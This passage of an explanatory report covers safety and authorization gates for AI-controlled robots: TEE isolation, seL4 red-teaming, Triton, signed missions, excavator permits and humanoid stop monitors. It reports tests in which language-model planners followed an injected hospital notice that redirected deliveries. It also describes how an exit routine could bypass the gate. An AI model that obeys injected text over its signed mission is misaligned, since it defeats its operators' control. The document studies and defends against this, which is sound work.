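At 27 microseconds each, four checks would take about a tenth of a millisecond, or 0.05% of the rover's cycle, so a designer who picks a suitable microcontroller has little reason to leave commands unchecked.

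Time spent in the Secure world can still disturb the ordinary controller. Many protected tasks block interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work, so that malicious software can't interfere partway through. The ordinary operating system keeps time by counting regular interrupts called ticks. Joia Neto and colleagues explain that the hardware records only one missed tick, so if ten pass during a protected task, nine are lost and the system's clock falls behind.

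If the slower brake check, which takes 502 microseconds, blocks interrupts and the clock ticks every 100 microseconds, each check loses about four ticks on average. At 200 checks a second, the clock loses about 80 milliseconds every second, and anything scheduled by it happens 8% late. The clock loses no time with the faster check or with a tick of 1 millisecond.

Longer tasks in the Secure world stop the ordinary system for longer. When Joia Neto and colleagues installed 128 kilobytes of new software from the Secure world, the ordinary system lost about 2.9 seconds. Its controller could not run during that time, and an arm that kept moving at 0.25 meters per second would travel more than 70 centimeters. In their remedy, the Secure world measures the elapsed time and corrects the ordinary system's clock and timers before handing back control. The controller still misses 2.9 seconds of work,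 so a robot should install updates only when it is standing still.

### Guaranteeing that the gate runs

An intruder who can't alter the gate may still keep it from running. In many TEE designs, the ordinary operating system decides when protected code runs. *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX* (Yuhala, Göttel et al., 2025) explains that Intel's two server TEEs, SGX and TDX, keep data secret and unaltered but don't guarantee processor time. SGX also relies on the untrusted operating system for the time. These TEEs suit cloud companies, which have a contract to keep programs running, but they are a poor basis for a gate that must act within milliseconds.

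Proof that the gate ran doesn't stop a compromised operating system from skipping it either. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) describes how a device can prove to an outside party that it ran a particular function. If the operating system never runs the gate, the outside party receives no proof, but by the time it notices, the arm may already have hit someone.

If the TEE alone controls the motor, no new command reaches the motor while the gate is waiting for the processor. But the motor may continue with the last command it received. On machines that can safely stop, a watchdog timer in the motor drive fixes this by cutting the power when the gate stops sending signals. The intruder can then stop the robot but can't make it move.

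A drone can't stop in midair, so Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster guarantees processor time to protected programs instead. A timer that Linux can't switch off regularly interrupts Linux and hands the processor to a small operating system in the trusted execution environment (TEE). That system gives each protected program a fixed share of processor time and limits Linux to its own budget. Firmware can also block Linux from turning off the power or slowing down the processor. The TEE controls the cable to the autopilot and the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Protected programs can still use Linux for files and network connections without waiting for it to respond.

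Habeeb and Chen tested Ringmaster on their drone with an obstacle that came into view only during the flight. When the route planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it made the drone fail to avoid the obstacle. When the planner ran in the TEE, they couldn't make the drone hit the obstacle even by crashing Linux completely. This is good evidence that the design works, though they don't report how many flights they made. The protected operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, a tiny fraction of Linux's size but nearly three times seL4's. Their threat model leaves out attackers with physical access to the drone.

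Habeeb and Chen found few real-world examples of TEEs that guarantee processor time. They observe that deployed machines seem to use TEEs mostly for secure boot and cryptography. A buyer who reads that a robot's processor has TrustZone therefore learns little about whether the robot's speed limits are protected.

Andersson, Klein and colleagues propose a similar division without a TEE. In their design, a complete operating system runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, on top of a small trusted program called a hypervisor. Each task can have an untrusted part that does the complex work and a trusted part that protects the machine. A separate scheduler runs the trusted parts, so the operating system can't delay them.

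### Testing a verified kernel against attackers

HACMS, a program that the US defense research agency DARPA began in 2012, ran the best-known test of isolation on real vehicles. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, seL4 separated the mission computer's critical functions from a Linux system that handled less critical tasks such as running the camera.

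A red team of professional attackers then tried to break the result. At the start of the program, they had taken over the vehicles without much difficulty. For the later test, the organizers gave them access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, but they couldn't reach flight control from there in the six weeks they had.

This was a fair test of the gate's situation because the attackers started inside the computer, and the gate's designer has to assume that the software next to it is hostile. The red team's failure alone would be limited evidence, since another team might have found a flaw given more time. It is stronger evidence when combined with the proofs, which rule out whole classes of errors in the kernel. But seL4 was only part of the defense. The HACMS teams also rewrote other software in languages that prevent common memory errors, and restricted which components could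 communicate. A company that installs seL4 but gives the Linux compartment access to the motor interface gets none of this protection.

### Triton and changes to safety logic

In 2017, malicious software later named Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These were industrial controllers, similar to the safety PLC in the pharmacy storeroom, that were meant to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. The attackers could change the controllers' programs over the plant's network.

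Nobody was hurt. In August, some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and went to a safe state. This shut down part of the plant and eventually led investigators to the intrusion. Engineers had designed the comparison between processors to catch random faults. It caught the attackers because they made a mistake, and an identical, valid change in every processor would have passed the check.

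The controllers had a key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allows them. A gate that shares no circuits with the AI can still be defeated by anyone able to rewrite its program. The calculated failure rate of a safety PLC doesn't include the risk of such tampering.

For the hospital robot, the safest rule is that nobody can change the gate's program or limits over the network. To change them, a technician has to turn a key on the robot, which cuts power to the motors until the technician turns it back. If the technician forgets, the robot won't move, so someone will notice. The Saudi plant, by contrast, could keep running with the key in the wrong position.

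This rule makes repairs slow. If the manufacturer finds an error in the gate, a hospital group with 500 robots needs 500 visits, and each robot either stands idle or runs with a known flaw until its visit. Signed updates over the network are faster, but an attacker who steals the signing key can change every robot at once. Longari and colleagues warn that any procedure for updating the Secure world gives attackers another way in. They therefore keep the brake controller, which may need frequent changes, outside the TEE and put only the check, its data and the emergency response inside. A small gate needs fewer updates, and therefore fewer visits.

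The hospital can also check for changes afterwards. In remote attestation, protected code on the robot calculates a fingerprint of the software in memory, signs it and sends it to a server, which compares it with the expected value. Joia Neto and colleagues found that measuring 256 kilobytes with interrupts blocked paused the ordinary system for 0.2 seconds or more. If interrupts are allowed, malicious software can move to a region already measured. *SMARM+* counters this by measuring memory in a shuffled order kept secret within the Secure world. While the robot is in its charging dock, the hospital can block interrupts during measurement because the pause is acceptable.

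### An intact check can still be wrong

When all of this works, it establishes that the intended check ran and that no other software altered it, but not that the check was a good one. These studies mostly assume that it was. Hasan and Mohan assume that their rules detect every attack, and Habeeb and Chen assume that the protected program contains no errors.

In the brake experiment, Longari and colleagues simulated a car braking from 35 to 5 meters per second, which normally takes 62.87 meters. Without the gate, an attack that drastically changed the target for wheel slip added 27.81 meters. The gate detected this attack in 0.18 seconds and switched to a backup controller, which cut the added distance to 1 meter. A subtle attack, which moved the target from 0.12 to 0.10, added 0.76 meters without the gate and 0.69 with it. The gate took 0.88 seconds to detect this attack, and there was little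 to correct because the attack barely affected the braking. The gate would never detect an attack that kept the slip inside the rule's bounds.

Longari and colleagues consider this acceptable, since brakes that stay within the bounds still work properly. That is reasonable for a car that stops 70 centimeters late, but less so for an arm working next to someone's hand. SCATE's rule for its robot arm allows each joint to turn up to 45 degrees, so it blocks a command for 60 degrees but would allow one for 40 even if a hand were in the way.

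Sensors are a further weakness. The brake gate trusts the readings that arrive over the car's network. Ringmaster does better, because Linux can't alter the lidar data on its way to the TEE. But as Feng and colleagues note, an attacker can deceive the sensor itself, for example with laser pulses that make it harder for a lidar to detect obstacles, or with false GPS signals. The TEE then applies the right rule to a false distance and lets the robot drive on.

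The syringe pump has the same problem with its instructions. Its gate counts how many times the motor pushes fluid into the patient and blocks any push beyond the permitted number, which was three in the experiment. If a nurse enters three pushes where the prescription calls for one, the gate allows all three, and the TEE prevents any other program from correcting the limit.

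## How can a gate tell an authorized command from one that is merely safe?

When the delivery robot follows the printed notice to Station 103 instead of Station 101, nobody authorized to change its destination has done so. A gate that checks only speed, distance and force would still approve the new route, because it stays within those limits. Running the gate in a TEE would prevent interference with those checks, but the gate would still approve the route.

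Tighter limits wouldn't help, because the two routes don't differ in anything the gate measures. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a robotics forum post by Julio, describes a working gate that never reads the person's instruction. It compares each action the model proposes with limits an engineer has declared for the device, so clever wording can't get an action past those limits. But driving to Station 103 is well within what a delivery robot can do, so this gate would allow it. To refuse, a gate needs a record of what the operator asked for and a way to check who wrote that record.

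### Signing the mission

*AuthGuard-R*, by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, creates the record before the robot sets off. A program called the mission compiler turns the request into a form with fixed fields. For this delivery, the main ones might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Robot | The identity of this delivery robot |
| Actions | Drive, carry, use the obstacle sensors |
| Object | Medicine package P1 |
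| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 |
| Limits | For example, a top speed |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| One-time number | A value that no earlier mission has used |

The form lists what the robot may do, and everything else is forbidden, including recording video or entering a private office. The compiler may use a language model to fill in the fields, so a conventional program checks the format and the operator confirms the content. If someone asks for "the package" to go to "the office", the compiler must ask which package and which office.

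The operator then signs the form with a private key, as a manufacturer signs firmware for secure boot. If anyone later changes 101 to 103, the signature is no longer valid, and only the holder of the key can produce a new one.

During the trip, the language model may propose anything. A program called the normalizer translates each proposal into fields that match the form. It must reject a proposal with a missing or ambiguous field, and it may not replace an unknown package with the nearest one. The gate compares the fields with the signed mission and refuses the proposal if any field doesn't match.

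A separate safety gate examines the same action. The robot acts only if both agree:

Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

Here a is the proposed action, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and t is the time. G_A is the authorization gate's output, and G_S is the safety gate's. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the safety gate can still stop an authorized trip if someone steps in front of the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava keep the gates separate partly so that the log shows which one blocked the action. They also advise against having a language model make both decisions, because the same manipulation could then corrupt both.

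A valid signature is not enough by itself, because someone could copy yesterday's signed mission and present it again. The gate keeps a register of completed missions and rejects any mission whose one-time number is already in it. If a technician restores the register from an old backup, the gate could accept yesterday's mission again, unless it has expired. The form also includes the robot's identity so that a mission for a small delivery robot can't authorize a stronger machine that accepts the same commands.

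### Where a value came from

A robot that ignored every sign would be of little use in a hospital. The notice about Station 101 might save it a wasted trip, and *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well robot models follow visual cues, includes signs that designate destinations. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) place the error after the robot has read such a text correctly, when the model treats an observation as a command.

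AuthGuard-R gives each value a provenance label that records where it entered the system, such as from the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a retrieved document or the model itself. The label doesn't indicate whether the value is true. Each field of the mission has a list of sources that may set it, and for the destination these are normally the operator and an authorized supervisor. The model can use text from the camera in planning, so it may contact the operator because of the notice. But the text can't change the destination, even if the model describes it as an official update.

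If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission that names Station 103. The gate then accepts the route it had refused.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because it receives the task, the text of the notice and everything else as one stream, and its answer doesn't show which input led to which word. Research on software agents usually applies a cautious rule, set out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule to a model's output, so that an attacker can't make a text trusted by having a model rephrase it. Applied strictly, the rule would make everything the robot's model writes untrusted as soon as the camera had read one sign. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that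 this could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

A signed mission avoids most of this difficulty when it names a single destination. The gate compares the proposed station with the signed one, so a matching "101" is acceptable even if the model has read misleading signs. The labels matter more if the mission allows both stations, because a planted notice could then determine which one the model picks, and either choice would pass the comparison.

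Hospitals could also make some notices trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "endorsement", a controlled exception that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the facilities department could print a signed code on its notices. The gate could then accept the code as evidence that a corridor is closed, but never as authorization for a new destination.

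### What the tests found

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models as planners. In each trial, untrusted input contradicted the mission.

| Planner | Trials | Planner followed the change | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 | 86 |
| Total | 240 | 109 | 109 |

The Claude Haiku 4.5 planner followed 19% of the changes, and the Qwen2.5 7B planner followed 72%. Of Haiku's 23 failures, 17 involved swapping one object for another. Both are small models, and stronger ones may well resist more of these changes. The main argument for keeping authorization outside the model is that the gate's decision doesn't depend on whether the model resists them.

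A record of 109 out of 109 is weaker evidence than it appears. The 109 actions belonged to only five kinds of deviation, such as a wrong destination or an excessive speed, and a gate that compares destinations correctly once will do so every time. Errors are more likely in the steps that supply the values it compares. In an early run, the robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition, so the gate let the robot return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

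They also built eleven unauthorized but physically safe actions by hand. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended. The two gates together rejected all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test. Seven is too few to show that the pair rarely obstructs normal work, because a pair that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would have about a 6% chance of accepting seven in a row, (2/3)⁷.

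A developer who replied to Julio's post reported that their own safety check was triggered in about 4% of harmless episodes. At that rate, a hospital with 200 deliveries a day would have about eight needless refusals. The developer asked Julio to publish his gate's false-refusal rate.

All the AuthGuard-R tests used symbolic actions, meaning descriptions such as "carry P1 to Station 103". They involved no robot or full simulator, so they don't show what happens when a robot misjudges its position or replans partway along its route.

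### From an approved action to an approved motion

An approved action still has to be turned into a movement, and conditions can change before the machine moves. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap for a simulated 30-tonne excavator. A trusted program first generates the complete motion. If the motion passes the checks, a gateway issues a single-use permit that expires after a limited time. The permit contains fingerprints of the action, the motion, the mission and the machine's starting position.

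Just before the excavator moves, the gateway checks that the fingerprints still match, that the operator hasn't withdrawn permission, and that the joints haven't drifted too far from where the motion begins. These checks prevent anyone from swapping in another motion, even one that a different approval would have allowed.

The researchers sent 552 attacks to each of several versions of the gateway. In 48 of them, no version could have started an unauthorized motion, which leaves 504:

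| What the gateway checked | Unauthorized motions started |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits, with or without physical limits | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the permit's validity at the start | 120 |
| Everything at approval and again at the start | 0 |

The physical checks made no difference. The attacks were meant to test authorization, so this result shows that physical checks contribute little to that task, not that they are useless. Provenance also mattered, because removing only that check from the full version allowed 48 unauthorized motions to start.

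The full version also admitted all 120 legitimate requests, with a median processing time of half a millisecond per case. A stricter version, which required the machine to be in exactly the same position as at approval, rejected 24 of the legitimate requests because of a 4-millimeter drift. The tests evaluated commands without using a real excavator.

### What must be trusted

The proofs in *AuthGuard-R* show that no planner, however badly it behaves, can get an action outside the signed mission past the gate. They depend on several other parts working correctly:

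- The **mission compiler** must turn the request into the right form, and the normalizer must describe each proposed action accurately.
- The **signing keys** must stay secret. A thief with the operator's key could send packages anywhere.
- The **clock** must be right, because setting it back could revive an expired mission.
- The **state estimate** must be right. If the robot is in Room 103 but its software places it in Room 101, the gate will approve a handover in the wrong room.
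- The **gate** itself must be free of errors and tampering, and commands must have no other way to reach the motors.

Even if all of these work, an operator may sign a mistaken mission, which the gate will then enforce.

The last item on the list also applies when the gate fails. If the gate's program crashes, the controller must not start accepting commands directly from the model. *CRAFT* (2026), a software framework for robot agents, divides roles similarly. Its planners can only propose actions, and only a separate supervisor can send them on.

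Moving the authorization gate into firmware or a protected chip is still only a proposal. Chepuri and Srivastava note that a small gate with fixed rules would make hardware isolation more practical, but their prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python. For a real robot, they suggest placing the gate between the planner and the software that carries out its actions, because commands at that point still name a package and a station.

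Commands closer to the motor no longer contain those names. A motor drive can enforce a torque limit with a current sensor and one number, but to enforce a location such as "Station 101", it would need an estimate of the robot's position, a map, and assurance that the right room is labeled "101" on the map. A barcode reader could identify "package P1", but only if someone made sure that each barcode was on the right package.

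Permits like the excavator's might avoid this problem. A gate near the controller would only compare a motion's fingerprint with the approved one, so it wouldn't need any information about Station 103. But the hospital would then have to trust the program that generates the motion. The method also suits a delivery robot less well than an excavator, which stays in one place while it digs. The robot changes its path whenever someone steps into the corridor, and it would need a new permit each time.

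A hospital could also attach the authorization check to a simpler actuator. If the medicine travels in a locked compartment that opens only for a staff badge from Station 101, a misdirected robot could still drive to Station 103, but nobody there could take the medicine. The lock needs a badge reader and a list of badges, but not the robot's map.

### Switches that an accident can't operate

The designers of nuclear weapons faced a similar problem. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell. One bomb's parachute opened, but neither bomb exploded. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Plummer and Greenwood, concludes that accidents often mimic the way a weapon is delivered. A sensor that detects a bomb falling can't determine whether anyone meant to drop it.

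Sandia's engineers responded in the 1970s with the "unique signal". A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation, and the only way through is a rugged switch called a stronglink. The switch lets energy through after it receives a particular sequence of two kinds of pulse, often 24 pulses long. In most designs, one wrong pulse locks it. There are 2²⁴ possible 24-pulse sequences, so random pulses would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing the right one.

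However, accidents don't produce random pulses. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) explains that a damaged system's wiring and circuit layout make some patterns more likely than others, and nobody can fully predict which. A simple alternation of the two pulses, for instance, might be quite likely. Engineers therefore choose irregular sequences that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

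They also keep the sequence out of the weapon, because a fault could release a stored copy. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a human must enter the signal that expresses intent. The same reasoning favors keeping the operator's signing key off the robot.

The unique signal protects against accidents, but not against deliberate unauthorized use. Mueller and colleagues note that the sequence is usually fixed and unclassified. A different device, the permissive action link, prevents anyone without a code from arming or launching a weapon. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to install these devices on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists possible aims for the devices, from stopping a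 single mentally ill person to preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces.

A digital signature can guard against both accidental and unauthorized commands, because a random fault or a person without the key is very unlikely to produce a valid one. But a signature check in a robot is only a program, whereas a closed stronglink physically blocks the energy.

### How much one signature should cover

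Wiesner also saw that the protection depends on who holds the code. He wrote that any level of command could hold it, and that giving it to the American custodian in the field would restore both the earlier readiness and the earlier, weaker control. The hospital faces a similar choice when it decides how much a signed mission should allow.

A narrow mission covers one package and one station, so each delivery needs its own signed form. If the hospital makes 200 deliveries a day and each form takes 20 seconds to read and sign, the staff spend about 67 minutes a day on forms. Every change of plan requires another form. People who sign 200 forms a day may also stop reading them, much as the Therac-25 operator at Tyler got used to pressing the key to proceed.

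A broad mission might allow the robot to take any package from the pharmacy to any nurse station until the end of the shift. This takes one signature, but with 40 packages and 12 stations, it authorizes 480 combinations, only 40 of which are correct. The printed notice can also misdirect deliveries again. Station 103 is now a permitted destination, so if the model follows the notice, the delivery passes every check.

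One compromise is for the operator to sign alternatives in advance, such as Station 101, or Station 103 if a trusted door sensor shows that Station 101 is closed. Another is to require more signatures for riskier actions. In *AuthGuard-R*, driving along a public corridor might need one approval, entering a restricted area two, and handling hazardous material several. The model can't lower the requirement by describing the action differently.

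A gate could also accept delegated permissions. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for software agents, lets the holder of a permission issue another for the same action and resource, but the new one can't expire later or allow more uses. Each morning, a ward manager could sign a permission for deliveries to Station 101, and nurses could issue single-use permissions from it during the day.

For routine deliveries, the most practical signer may be the hospital's ordering system, an option Chepuri and Srivastava also allow. If each order already names a package and a station, the system can issue a narrow mission for that order without taking up anyone's time. The signature proves only that the order came from that system, so anyone who can enter a false order can send the robot to the wrong place with a valid mission.

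None of these measures helps with a change that nobody anticipated. If Station 101 is closed and the mission names no alternative, the robot has to wait with the medicine until an authorized person signs a new mission. After the original mission expires at 14:30, the gate also blocks delivery to Station 101, even if the station has reopened.

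## What if stopping or refusing is the dangerous choice?

When the authorization gate refuses a delivery, the robot waits in the corridor with the medicine. The patient may suffer from the delay, but the stationary robot injures nobody. Most safety functions similarly assume that a machine without power is harmless, however badly its controlling software has failed. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive" assumption.

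It is only roughly true even for ordinary machines. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns that a robot's capacitors, springs and pressurized cylinders can hold hazardous energy. And if the storeroom arm has pinned a pharmacist against a shelf, cutting the power makes the brakes clamp, so the pharmacist stays pinned. For some machines, the assumption fails altogether:

| Machine | What can happen if the power goes off | Safer response |
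|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Stand still in balance, or sit down |
| Aircraft in flight | It loses thrust and, in many designs, steering | Keep flying under a simpler controller |
| Surgical robot | Its instruments stay inside the patient | Hold still until the surgeon can withdraw them |
| Car in traffic | It comes to rest in a lane where others may hit it | Pull over, then stop |

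These responses depend on sensors, software and power that still work after something has gone wrong. Car engineers call the state that the machine should reach a "minimum risk condition", and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to walking robots.

### A robot that has to keep its balance

Ding and colleagues built the Siemens cell to find out how far conventional safety equipment can protect people from a humanoid. A Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, carries a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3-by-1.5-meter space. A conveyor encloses most of the space, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, the safety PLC sends a stop message over a wireless PROFIsafe link. A software controller on the robot's computer receives the message and instructs the walking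 software to halt and stand.

The cell has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. In Siemens' reference calculation for an emergency stop, two contactors with a known failure rate carry out the last step. The humanoid relies on its balancing software instead, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. The robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated either. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete system, although engineers can assess everything up to the PLC's stop message by the usual methods.

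A humanoid that has stopped also stays balanced only while its software keeps working. If the software crashes, an arm with its brakes on stays in place, but a humanoid could fall onto someone who has walked up to it, even a minute after stopping correctly.

The humanoid can topple if it stops too abruptly. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

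The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a stand. Everything before that, from the light curtain to the robot's receipt of the message, takes at most about 0.12 seconds when the wireless link works normally. The worst case is therefore about 1.1 seconds. With the usual separation formula and C = 128 millimeters, the curtain must stand at least

1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimeters

or about 1.9 meters from the nearest point the robot can reach. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, and about three times the distance for a fixed arm that stops in 0.3 seconds. It also leaves out the robot's own movement. A humanoid walking toward the curtain at 0.5 meters per second would cover up to another 0.55 meters in that time. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting where and how fast the robot walks.

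Even 1.1 seconds may be too short. It assumes the wireless message takes at most 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog timer allows 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to about 1.3 seconds. The robot halted in balance in all twelve broken-link trials, but the slowest halt took 1.3 seconds. The watchdog accounts for only 0.19 seconds of that, so the robot itself probably needed slightly more than the budgeted 1.0 second. At 1.3 seconds, the required distance is 2.2 meters.

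Ding and colleagues report results only for the broken link. They also planned 20 to 30 trials each for emergency stops and for people entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They leave three questions for later work: how the stopping distance grows with speed, how often the system stops needlessly, and how much message loss it tolerates. Stopping mid-grasp may also leave the cube half held.

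Digit 5, Agility Robotics' humanoid for warehouses, monitors for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*). A seated robot doesn't have as far to fall if its power fails, so sitting is closer to a conventional safe state. But the robot's sensors and AI must first detect the person, and it then needs time and working balance to sit down.

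### Predicting whether a robot can still stop

A gate can keep a wheeled robot out of a stairwell by calculating its stopping distance. A humanoid has too many joints and changing contacts with the floor for an exact calculation, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether the robot could stop safely from its current state. The monitor can trigger a stop early if the network predicts that the robot can't stop safely or soon won't be able to.

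The stop is a separate, fixed program that brings the robot to a standing posture with its arms in a set position. To train the monitor, the researchers recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it to another area and releasing it. They loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator, ran the stopping program from each one, and labeled the moment unsafe if the robot fell or hit something. They then sampled more heavily around the moments the monitor had misclassified.

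Most of the unsafe moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The robot typically stood firmly on both feet, but its upper body hit something during the stop. So in this task, the stopping program often directly caused the collision.

The monitor's designers can trade missed dangers against false alarms by moving a threshold. The first two columns of results below come from simulation. The last two apply them to an invented day in which the monitor makes 1,000 checks and the robot is really unable to stop safely in 10 of them:

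| Setting | Unsafe states detected | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% | 0.06 | 376 |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% | 0.6 | 64 |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% | 1.8 | 11 |

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of the unsafe states but recognized only 70.0% of the safe ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. This has some basis, because a SIL 2 function that is needed less than once a year is allowed to fail up to one in every 100 times. But a working humanoid could need its monitor many times a day, and SIL 2 allows a function used that often to fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a monitor that missed 0.62% of them would fail about once in 160 hours.

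A higher score would not settle the matter either. The 99.4% is a share of simulated states from one task, and it depends on conditions the robot will not always meet. When the researchers increased the floor's friction in the simulator, detection fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the feet gripped the floor and the robot tipped over them. A hospital could cause a similar change by laying new flooring. The score also excludes sensor and computer failures. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, the humanoid maker's chief executive, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". The Siemens engineers, three of whom helped write the monitor study, write in their own later study that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

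A monitor also needs a fallback for when the robot can no longer stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot fall in that case, with its joints resisting the movement to soften the fall. Two networks estimate whether a stop will succeed, and the robot attempts it only if both estimates have been favorable for five control steps in a row.

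The stopping program succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements, but it was much less reliable at 2 to 3 meters per second. In a separate test on familiar movements, the two networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9%. They also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would have fallen unnecessarily in about one in ten of those cases. On the unfamiliar human movements, a combination of the two estimates wrongly approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

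Long and colleagues then made 150 attempts with a real G1. It failed to stop in one to three of 30 attempts on each of the three easiest movements, and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. They didn't record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the networks' own output, so these trials are not an independent check of the networks. They note that a robot in mid-stride may be unable to stop now but able to stop a moment later if it carries on. Their system does not account for this, so it may choose a fall when another step would have been safer.

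### A standard for robots that balance

IEEE (2025), an engineering association, observes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. According to ISO's proposal, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around.

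The new standard will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalog entry, *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026, ISO was consulting on a committee draft. DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for manufacturers, reported in September that none of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published.

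The draft still has to pass further votes, so the EU's Machinery Regulation will probably apply before the standard is ready. Until the standard is ready, manufacturers have to justify their own solution to the stopping problem. China is also at an early stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the government opened a week-long consultation in December on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety.

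ISO 25785-1 would not directly help the hospital, because it covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO lists medical robots as one example of what it doesn't cover. A separate second part, on complete installations, is planned.

### When permission ends in mid-movement

Stopping can also be the wrong response for an ordinary wheeled robot. Suppose the signed mission expires at 14:30 while the arm is lifting medicine off the pharmacy desk. If the gate refuses every command from then on, it also refuses the command to put the medicine down.

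Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that physical actions are not "atomic". A database can cancel a half-finished transaction and restore the earlier records. A robot that has lifted a package halfway has to make another movement to get rid of it, and that movement needs permission too. Engineers should therefore plan and approve an exit for each stage of a task:

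| Stage | If the robot freezes | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along the corridor | It may block a hospital bed | Move to the wall and wait |
| Reaching with an empty gripper | The arm sticks out over the desk | Fold the arm in |
| Lifting the package | The package hangs in the air | Put it back on the desk |
| Handing it to a nurse | Both are holding the package | Let go, or hold still and call for help |

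The handover problem has no purely technical solution. Letting go completes a delivery that is no longer authorized, while holding on could keep urgent medicine from a nurse. Someone responsible has to choose between them in advance, and Gill-Lakhowal advises keeping a record of who approved the exit.

Withdrawn permission also differs from a hazard. The safety function has to stop the arm at once if a person steps in front of it, but when an operator cancels the mission, the movement may be as safe as it was a second earlier, so the robot usually has time for an orderly exit. If both happen together, the hazard has to take priority, so the arm stops for the person and begins the exit only when the way is clear.

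Industry already has some planned exits. PackML, a common scheme for the operating states of packaging machines, distinguishes an orderly stop from an abort. Process engineers choose whether a valve opens or closes when it loses power, and may set a cooling valve to open. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking whether such arrangements cover every action the robot can now take. A language model that can combine movements in new ways may reach a stage where nobody has planned an exit.

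The exit must not become a way around the gate. If the model could make any movement it called an exit, it could finish the delivery after losing permission. A safer design stores a few exits outside the model, limits how long they may take, and has the gate allow nothing else.

Engineers test the arrangement by withdrawing authorization at random points in the task and comparing the machine's response with the approved plan. They should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. If the message takes two seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 meters per second travels half a meter before it reacts.

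Random tests can miss short stages. Suppose a lift takes 20 seconds and the exit fails only during the half-second when the gripper is closing. Each random test has a 1 in 40 chance of hitting that half-second, so engineers would need about 119 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They can run most of these in simulation and add tests at the moments when the gripper closes, the package leaves the desk and someone else takes hold of it.

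### Lufthansa flight 2904

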